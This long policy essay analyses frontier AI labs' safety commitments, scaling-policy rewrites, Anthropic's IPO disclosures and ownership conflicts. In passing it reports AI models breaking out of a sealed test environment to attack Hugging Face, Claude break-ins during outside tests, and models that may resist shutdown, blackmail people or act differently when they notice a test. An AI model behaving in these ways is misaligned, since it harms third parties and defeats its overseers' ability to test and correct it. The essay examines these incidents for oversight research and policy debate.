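The shock explains much of the interest in slowing down. OpenAI, the follower, acted first because of its own accident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* came out on 18 August, 25 days before Amodei's essay. By then the company had paused one type of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of that type, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

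The two companies' promises are the clearest case of copying in the record, as far as the announcement goes. A shared shock can't explain why both promised the same unusual form of oversight on the same day. The promises also came 17 days before the White House accord, so OpenAI wasn't carrying out that agreement.

OpenAI signed agreements with its first four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. By then, the accord had encouraged companies to bring in outside auditors, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the industry. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the promise. California sued OpenAI on the day of the signing, but OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the agreements, so the lawsuit can't have prompted them.

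The access was also narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

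Anthropic, which OpenAI was copying, had not set a very high standard. It named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October Anthropic also agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and is one of OpenAI's four assessors.

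Because of the episode, outsiders now work inside both companies, which few people would have predicted at the start of the year. But OpenAI was much quicker to copy the promise of access than to provide it, as one would expect if recruits and journalists respond mainly to announcements.

### Expensive practices

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked Amodei whether Anthropic still behaved like a company devoted to safety. In his reply this autumn, which thezvi published, Amodei gave more examples of safety measures, all from the past year, that had cost Anthropic a lot of business. The list shows that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, but it also includes some of the best evidence that rivals don't copy its safety measures.

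Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they also block legitimate research. Competitors haven't matched this strictness, and Amodei says they sometimes "sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities". Customers here reward the less cautious company, which discourages competitors from copying Anthropic's filters.

Anthropic also refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries. Amodei says that, as far as he knows, it was the first frontier company to do so and is still the only one. People disagree about whether this makes anyone safer, but if rivals copied costly practices to attract recruits, one of them might have copied this one by now.

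In a third example, it's less clear whether OpenAI copied Anthropic. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it gave them to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by doing this. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra too, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes its stricter requirements to the Hugging Face incident and doesn't credit Anthropic's example.

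These cases fit the hypothetical recruiting figures. Rivals copied a published policy and a promise of access, which required little sacrifice at first, but mostly didn't copy practices that lose customers. But Amodei chose his examples to show sacrifice, so he may have left out sacrifices that other companies also made.

### How safety promises came to depend on rivals

Until 2026, Anthropic's most distinctive promise was to stop development if it couldn't make its models safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company accepted in the original version that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

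Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, likewise argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

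No rival had yet forced Anthropic to act. It wrote in February, and still writes, that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its other reasons were that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done little, and some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

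Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company less honest about what its models can do. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer an open admission to a promise they doubted Anthropic would keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish regular reports on its models' overall risk.

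Three of Anthropic's current promises depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
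| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

There is a large gap between the first two promises. If even one careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and can't say that every rival is safe, so neither promise requires it to wait. Suppose four competitors are close to building such a model and each has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, independently of the others. The chance that all four meet it is only 41%.

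In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which it had not said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The addition still leaves the decision to the company.

OpenAI had made its own safeguards depend on rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The company wrote in its April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute.

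The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is narrower than that summary. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", it says publicly that it is lowering them, and it keeps the safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

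A clause like this lets a developer lower its safety standards a long way, but not below those of its weakest competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stopped only 50%, OpenAI could in principle cut its own to 51%. The argument for allowing this is reasonable when the danger comes from a malicious user, who can switch to the rival's model. It is much less convincing for accidents. If one company's agents are likely to break into other people's computers, a second company with equally careless containment adds more break-ins.

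Anthropic had such a clause before OpenAI did. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, covered cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's clause appeared six months later, so as the race to the top spread the frameworks, the exception to them spread too. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have wanted the same protection against a reckless competitor.

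Williams and Freund feared that the February rewrite would give other companies an excuse to weaken their promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz summed up a common reaction among people who follow the company: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

So far, the largest rivals haven't clearly copied Anthropic's February retreat on safety. Google DeepMind added a new set of capability levels to its framework in April 2026, according to an update to its original announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework and applying tougher safeguards in training. The Hugging Face attack probably influenced OpenAI's changes more than anything Anthropic did, and it may have hidden any tendency to copy Anthropic's retreat.

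OpenAI's rewrite is already later than the company expected. The 2025 text says OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in hacking, but still referred readers to the 2025 framework. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the clause on rivals seems to remain in force.

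### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices that Anthropic calls the top are still "woefully inadequate". The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades give his view some support, since Anthropic came first with a C+. If he is right, rivals could copy everything Anthropic does and still be unsafe, while its success at the frontier pushed them all to move faster. He also argues that Amodei's own footnote undermines the case for leading, because a company can set an example from second place while doing less to speed up the race.

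Calvin made a related complaint. His objections to Anthropic included its deals for $500 billion of computing power, the February rewrite, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei answered that most of this follows from a strategy Anthropic has had for years, and that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He defended the rewrite as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including the remark about second place, but he thinks the sacrifices it has made for safety far outweigh the items on Calvin's list.

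This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic doesn't mean what it says, but a weaker one to Mowshowitz, because a company can make sacrifices for years without its rivals following. To show that leading justifies the extra speed, Amodei would need cases in which competitors adopted a burdensome practice because Anthropic had, and would not have done so if Anthropic had been second. The September promise comes closest, but OpenAI has only partly kept it.

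A newer case may be more informative. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, so that AI doesn't speed up its own development too quickly. He recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said that no incident had prompted this. A waiting period delays a developer's work every time it builds a better model, and no law requires one. If OpenAI or Google adopts one without a new accident or a government order, Amodei will have much better evidence than he has now that rivals copy the leader's safety practices. His critics will also have some evidence for their view if those companies settle on 14 days rather than 60.

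## How a very high valuation changes what firms reveal

Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period eleven days after its shares began trading. A disaster would wipe out the future profits that investors are paying for, so the company has good reason to be careful. It also has good reason to disclose less, because frightening news would lower its share price.

### Reputation as a bond

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why customers can trust a company to deliver quality that no contract could enforce. Customers pay a trusted company more than its product costs to make. The company would lose this extra profit if customers caught it cheating, so it has a reason to keep quality high.

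Suppose a developer's reputation brings in an extra $6 billion a year, and it discounts future profit at 10% a year. The reputation is then worth $60 billion. If skipping some safety tests would save $15 billion, the developer is better off running them if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If the reputation were worth $300 billion, that threshold would fall to 5%.

Investors think of Anthropic this way. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who expects a serious failure to damage business customers' trust and notes that safety is central to the company's brand. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Part of the bond could therefore disappear quickly. But Klein and Leffler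 assumed that customers discover poor quality after they buy. Buyers of AI models usually can't, so a developer may post a very large bond and rarely risk losing it.

A high valuation also gives a company more to lose in court. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose only $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $400 billion. One worth $1.5 trillion could have to pay the full $500 billion. Insurance may not help much. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

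The best-known evidence comes from banks. Franchise value is the future profit a company loses if it fails or its reputation collapses. In 1990 Michael Keeley argued that growing competition had made American banks riskier by eroding their franchise value. Because the government insured their deposits, banks could keep the gains from a successful gamble and leave the insurer much of the bill for a failed one. Suppose a gamble pays $10 billion half the time and otherwise ruins the bank. A bank with a franchise worth $4 billion gains $3 billion on average by taking it, while one with a franchise worth $30 billion loses $10 billion.

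Keeley found that large banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought they were safer.

Later work weakened Keeley's case. In 2005 John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò pointed out that banks with little competition charge more for loans, which pushes borrowers into riskier ventures and can leave the banks with more bad debts. Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu tried to explain why some very profitable banks took enormous risks before the 2008 financial crisis, which Keeley's theory would not predict. They argued that a profitable main business lets a bank borrow more and gamble on a larger scale. Anthropic's valuation similarly gives the company more to protect, but also helps it pay to build more powerful models sooner.

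### When managers defend a share price

Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, called a company overvalued if, except by luck, it cannot deliver the performance its share price requires. Managers who realise this can admit it and watch the price fall, or try to look as though growth will continue. Jensen guessed that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, was worth about $30 billion when its market value was $70 billion. Its managers destroyed the $30 billion business by defending the $40 billion excess with false accounts and overhyped ventures.

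He thought the usual remedies would fail. A board would probably replace a chief executive who proposed to bring the share price down, and paying managers in shares makes the temptation worse. But his cases are all companies that ended badly, so they can't show how many overvalued companies told the truth.

Nobody knows whether Anthropic is overvalued. If investors eventually pay 25 times yearly profit for it, a value of $1.66 trillion requires about $66 billion of profit a year, nearly as much as its entire annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. That revenue is growing very fast, so the target may be realistic. But if managers came to doubt that they could reach it, it would be much harder for them to announce a safety problem that delayed the next model.

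There is broader evidence that managers hold back bad news. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) measured how share prices moved when companies changed their dividends or forecast their earnings. Suppose each piece of news is worth 1% of a company's share price. If managers release good pieces at once but save up bad ones until they have four, investors will see many rises of 1% and a few falls of 4%. Kothari and colleagues found that prices did react more to bad news than to good, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

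According to *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, the gap narrowed after 2000, when American regulators stopped companies from tipping off favoured investors early. This method can't detect hidden news directly, and the gap may exist because investors react more strongly to bad news, although Kothari and colleagues tested several rival explanations.

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. In *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) took short selling beyond what public information could explain as a sign that managers knew of undisclosed bad news. Companies with this sign disclosed less bad news than others. Managers withheld more when they had stronger reasons to support the share price and less when they faced a greater risk of lawsuits.

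A company about to sell shares has an especially strong reason to delay bad news. Boehme, Fotak and May found that companies delay bad surprises so they can raise money on better terms, according to Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay*. Managers can also keep quiet about news that affects their whole industry, but this seems rare. Jonathan Rogers, Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman found only 11 to 18 likely cases among 735 combinations of industry and year, according to Outlook Business. Such silence was more common where managers had large holdings of shares or options.

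Some companies do warn investors early. A summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Communicating Private Information to the Equity Market before a Dividend Cut* (2013), reports that shares fell by an average of 3.2% when a company first hinted that it might cut its dividend. When the cut came, they fell less than shares of companies that had given no hint. The companies most likely to prepare investors had poor current profits but good long-term prospects, which is how Anthropic's investors would like to see Anthropic.

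All these studies concern financial news, which eventually has to appear in the accounts. George Mason University's *'Nothing to see here'* (2025) quotes a researcher who found that managers delay bad news until compulsory filings force them to disclose it. A safety fault may never show up in a filing, so a developer can keep delaying disclosure.

### How the same valuation can make a company careful and secretive

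An example with invented numbers combines the two effects. A developer that discloses a serious fault loses 4% of its value. If it hides the fault, there is a 30% chance that someone else exposes it, in which case the developer loses 10% of its value and pays $10 billion in fines and damages. Beforehand, the developer can spend $1 billion on prevention, which cuts the chance of such a fault from 12% to 2%.

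| | Developer worth $100 billion | Developer worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it discloses | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| Loss if someone exposes it | $20 billion | $110 billion |
| Average loss if it hides the fault | $6 billion | $33 billion |
| What prevention is worth to it | $0.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Chance of exposure above which it discloses | 20% | 36% |

The smaller developer doesn't pay for prevention, so it has a 12% chance of a fault, but it admits any fault it has. The larger one pays for prevention and has only a 2% chance, but it hides the faults that still occur. The larger company is therefore safer, but its reliability is at most three in ten, while the smaller company's is perfect.

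Valuation affects whether a company discloses here because the $10 billion penalty does not grow with the company's value. The penalty is half of the smaller developer's loss from exposure but only a small part of the larger one's. If every loss grew in proportion to value, valuation would not affect the choice. When the chance of exposure is 30%, the penalty would have to exceed $33 billion to make the larger company disclose.

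No one knows the real chance that a hidden safety fault would be exposed, but researchers have estimated it for accounting fraud. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared the frauds that surfaced at those companies with those that surfaced elsewhere, and estimated that only about a third normally come to light. If the chance were also one in three for the fault in the example, the smaller developer would disclose it and the larger one would still hide it, though by a narrow margin.

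A very high valuation may also affect whether faults are exposed. Employees who own shares lose money when they report a fault. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2016 that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while they were misreporting their accounts, and that among those companies, the ones that gave more options were less likely to face a whistle-blower.

On the other hand, listing its shares exposes a company to short sellers, who need only the share price to fall. A rival that publicizes a safety problem at Anthropic also has to worry about where the departing customers go and whether they lose faith in AI altogether. A fund that had sold five million borrowed shares at $126 would make $63 million from a 10% drop, enough to pay for a lot of safety testing.

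Short sellers may exaggerate, and a volatile price can ruin them even if they are right. Anyone who bet against Anthropic at its November low was down about 70% nine days later. Jensen was puzzled that short selling had not stopped the overvaluation of the late 1990s, and concluded that boards should at least listen to what short sellers know.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in late October. It devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warned that its models might resist shutdown or try to blackmail people into keeping them running. It also said that models that help build their successors may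 pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported.

Anthropic's most useful admissions concern the limits of its own tests. In the draft that leaked in September, it wrote that models may recognise when they are being tested, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It also wrote that it may not discover some of a model's abilities until after release. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had said elsewhere that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work.

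Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and so hurt Anthropic's own business. A leading developer that believes this has little reason to publicise a rival's failure.

People disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. The State of AI observes that Anthropic used to have little to lose by talking about existential risk, because it helped the company stand out, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down a good deal. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling its models as ordinary engineering, and understates its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company.

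Long lists of risks are also normal in such filings, partly because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned about. A reader of Anthropic's list learns that a model might resist shutdown, but not how often Claude did so last month or in what circumstances. The prospectus therefore does little to make safety policing more reliable, because reliable policing depends on specific faults becoming known in time.

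Anthropic's filing put two messages in one public document. The company had warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems able to build their own successors might make humans more likely to lose control. It described to investors a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, Mint reported. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it completes this cycle. A private company can tell investors one thing and the public another for years, but this is much harder in a prospectus that anyone can download.

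### What securities law can force out

American law gives Anthropic two main reasons not to mislead investors. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood, or misleads by leaving out a fact, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving intent to deceive. Their damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the $83 they sold for. At the low of $73.85, the 980 million shares sold were worth about $9 billion less than buyers had paid, which is roughly the most those buyers could have claimed. At $126, they could have claimed nothing. Investors can also sue over later statements, but they generally have to show that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless.

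The law punishes half-truths much more than silence. Listed companies must file regular reports and disclose certain events promptly, but they have no general duty to reveal every important fact immediately. In 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed that investors can't use the main rule on misleading statements to sue over silence alone. A developer that publishes only some of its safety results may therefore face more legal risk than one that publishes none.

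In March 2018, Google staff found a flaw in the company's social network, Google+, that had left private details of up to 500,000 users open to outside software developers. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, who were then pursuing Facebook over a similar matter. Google fixed the flaw but did not disclose it, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not changed materially. The Wall Street Journal reported the flaw that October. Shareholders sued, and an appeals court let the main part of their case proceed. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million, about 0.05% of what the company was worth when it hid the flaw.

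A company's value also affects which faults it has to disclose, because the test is whether a reasonable investor would consider them important. A fault that costs $1 billion takes 1% off a company worth $100 billion, but only 0.06% off one worth $1.66 trillion. A very valuable developer can therefore withhold a fault that a smaller one would have to report. Harm to outsiders counts toward this test only if it is likely to cost shareholders money.

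Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposes a stronger duty in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting. At many companies, an independent auditor also checks these controls. Zhang wants similar rules for critical AI-safety controls. She points out that Anthropic has now reported four break-ins by Claude during outside tests, and that they stemmed from organisational failures, which auditors are used to looking for.

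The most promising part of Sarbanes-Oxley is the idea of a material weakness, a gap in controls that could let a serious error through. A company has to report the gap even if no error has happened yet. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI might have had to report, before its models attacked Hugging Face, that they could reach the internet from a sealed test environment. Since companies make these assessments once a year, the AI rule would also need a much shorter deadline.

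Financial audits give some reason for caution, though. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found in 2012 that only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. Large companies and those that needed outside capital were less likely to have reported them, and Anthropic is large and needs outside capital. AI safety may also be harder to check, because accountants have shared standards for judging accounts, while Anthropic concedes that its models may behave differently when they notice a test.

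Zhang also expects shareholders to hold managers to account. Anthropic's shareholders can sue or sell, but they can't outvote the seven founders, who control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share. A separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Because investors can't remove managers, managers can put safety ahead of the share price, but they can also hide a fault without investors removing them for it. The founders also have a financial stake in the share price. Dario Amodei's 245 million shares gained almost $13 billion in value between 25 November and 4 December.

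### The statement on the eve of trading

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published "MisAnthropic", a statement criticising Anthropic for retreating from its commitments. The statement also said that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It accused Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that served the company's own interests. At least 80 people had signed by then, and more than 1,000 later did, the centre reports in *AISN #86*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic privately boasted to investors about self-improvement as a "competitive advantage".

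The campaign's timing shows how a high valuation attracts critics. In February, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause, but the campaign came when millions of people were deciding whether to buy its shares. Investors were not much impressed, and the shares rose on their first day. The statement contained no new test result or incident. It criticized what the company had said and done in public, so investors can learn more from it about Anthropic's priorities than about faults in Claude.

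Mint reported that the campaign's best-known signatories included academics such as the economist Oliver Hart, as well as Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. None of Anthropic's main competitors led the campaign.

### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June, but in September Sam Altman ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company had to be free to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest.

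The cancellation of Astra 6.1 two weeks later fits that explanation. But OpenAI had been leaning towards delaying its own listing since June, when markets were unsettled and SpaceX's newly listed shares rose and then tumbled. Its finance chief told staff in August that the company would probably list in 2027 or sooner, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026).

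A private company has no public share price that can fall when it admits a problem, which may make candour easier. But OpenAI spent the autumn raising money, so it too needed to impress investors, who can ask for confidential information that the public never sees. OpenAI publishes no prospectus or quarterly reports, and short sellers can't easily profit from its faults.

Anthropic made its first costly safety announcement as a listed company when it said it would delay training its next model. Its shares reached a record high four days later. Other news was also moving the shares, so this is weak evidence that investors don't mind such announcements, but someone worried about shareholder pressure would not have predicted it.

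### Who gains when the leader's value rises

Several of the companies best able to find faults in Claude own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power, or both. Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.7%, according to an amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon had invested $13 billion by the time of the listing, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At $126 a share, Amazon's stake is worth about $240 billion, and Google's is worth almost as much.

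Microsoft and Nvidia own less of Anthropic than Amazon and Google do. Both bought shares in the private sale alongside the listing, in which Google and Nvidia spent $10 billion each, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that only Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, appear as significant shareholders, so Anthropic did not have to disclose Microsoft's and Nvidia's total holdings.

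| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | What Anthropic has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% (23.8% if it converted all its notes) | Invested in early 2026 | At least $110 billion of cloud computing |
| Google | 13.7% | None reported | $111 billion of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | Below 5% | About 27% in October 2025, since diluted | $31 billion of cloud computing |
| Nvidia | Below 5% | Invested in early 2026 | Use of its chips, mostly through cloud companies |

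OpenAI buys from the same suppliers. In autumn 2025 it committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud and $38 billion on Amazon's. It trains on Nvidia's chips and has rented computing power from Google.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That monthly rate is more than half of Anthropic's current revenue. The chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed about $29 billion of the debt behind Google chips that Anthropic leases, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

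Owning part of a rival makes exposing it less attractive. Suppose a scandal takes $100 billion off Anthropic's value and brings Google new business worth $27 billion. With a 13.7% stake in Anthropic, Google would lose $13.7 billion on its shares and gain only about $13 billion overall. If the scandal also caused alarm about AI in general that cost Google $15 billion, Google would lose nearly $2 billion, whereas without the stake it would still gain $12 billion. Amazon's own models are less popular, so it might win only $5 billion of business and lose $14.7 billion on its shares.

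Ignoring spillovers, a part-owner gains by exposing a company only if it captures a share of the company's lost value that is larger than its ownership stake. The leader's valuation doesn't affect this comparison, but a very high one makes the sums large enough for a chief executive to notice.

Supply contracts probably do less to discourage suppliers from exposing Anthropic's faults than the contracts' size suggests. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft most of what it has promised even if it uses less computing power, so they lose that money only if it runs into serious financial trouble, though they might still lose later contracts. Anthropic also depends on its cloud suppliers, and it warns investors that they sell competing models and could favour their own, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Exposing a fault in Google's Gemini would be risky for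 Anthropic while it trains Claude on Google's machines.

A part-owner has a reason to prevent disasters. Google owns shares in Anthropic, so if Google's engineers found a dangerous flaw in Claude, they would be more likely to warn Anthropic privately. Claude might become safer without anyone outside the two companies learning of the flaw.

Evidence on whether shared ownership weakens competition comes mainly from airlines, and economists dispute it. A few large investment funds owned shares in most of the big American airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices on the same routes as ownership changed, and estimated in 2018 that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and found no such effect. They traced the link with prices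 to each airline's share of the route, which is part of the measure of shared ownership. The 2018 result also depended on assumptions about who controlled airlines in bankruptcy.

That argument is about funds that own several competitors. Google's motive is clearer because it owns part of a competitor directly, so its managers don't have to guess what a distant shareholder wants. The airline case will apply more closely to Anthropic after it joins the Nasdaq 100 this month, because funds that track the index will own it along with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

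Jihwon Park and colleagues found in 2019 that companies disclosed more about themselves when their investors also owned shares in their competitors, plausibly because those investors lose less when a competitor learns something useful. An AI developer that shares owners with its competitors might therefore publish more about its own safety work but have less reason to expose their failures.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has a reported stake in Anthropic, so they have the least conflicted motive of its rivals to expose its problems. But California is suing OpenAI over its own agents, and Meta scores near the bottom for openness.

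The leader's valuation can also affect its independent critics. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the organisations working on AI safety and are now almost their only funders. It also says that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs. The centre is campaigning against Anthropic and probably exaggerates. For years the largest funder was Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, though he was also an early investor in Anthropic.

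Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $100 billion at November's low and about $170 billion at the record price. Much of this will go to causes unrelated to AI, but even a small part would be a large sum for a field of small non-profits. A non-profit that hopes for some of it has a reason to want the share price to stay high.

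## Agreements among competitors: shared standards or shared silence

There are few enough frontier developers that their leaders can sit around one table, as they did at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each company gains little by exposing the others' faults alone. A group this small could make up for that by agreeing to check one another, or it could agree, perhaps without discussing it, not to expose one another's faults.

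### Why silence needs no inspector

An example with invented numbers shows why small groups agree more easily. An agreement is worth $10 billion a year to an industry, which its members share equally. A company that breaks the agreement takes the whole $10 billion a year until the others notice, and then the agreement collapses and nobody gains anything more. Each company values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, so a steady income is worth five times its yearly amount.

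A member that breaks the agreement earns $10 billion once if the others notice within a year. With four members, each earns $2.5 billion a year by keeping the agreement, which is worth $12.5 billion, so all four keep it. With ten members, each share is worth only $5 billion, so any member would earn more by breaking the agreement.

This reasoning applies both to a promise to test thoroughly and to a promise to keep quiet about rivals' faults, but cheating is much easier to spot in the second case. Everyone can see when a company publishes a rival's fault, while a company that skimps on promised tests may go unnoticed for years. If the others take three years to notice, cheating is worth $24.4 billion, and the promise would hold only between two companies, whose shares would be worth $25 billion each. Four companies could therefore stay silent without outside help, but they would need an inspector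 to make sure they all test.

Companies that suffer from each other's accidents have reasons both to prevent them and to hide them. Nuclear operators can protect themselves only by prevention, because a reactor meltdown can't be hidden. But a product flaw may stay secret for years, and how companies respond to it depends largely on whether poor performers are penalized and whether outsiders can see the results.

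### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it has shown them to the assembled chief executives at a yearly meeting.

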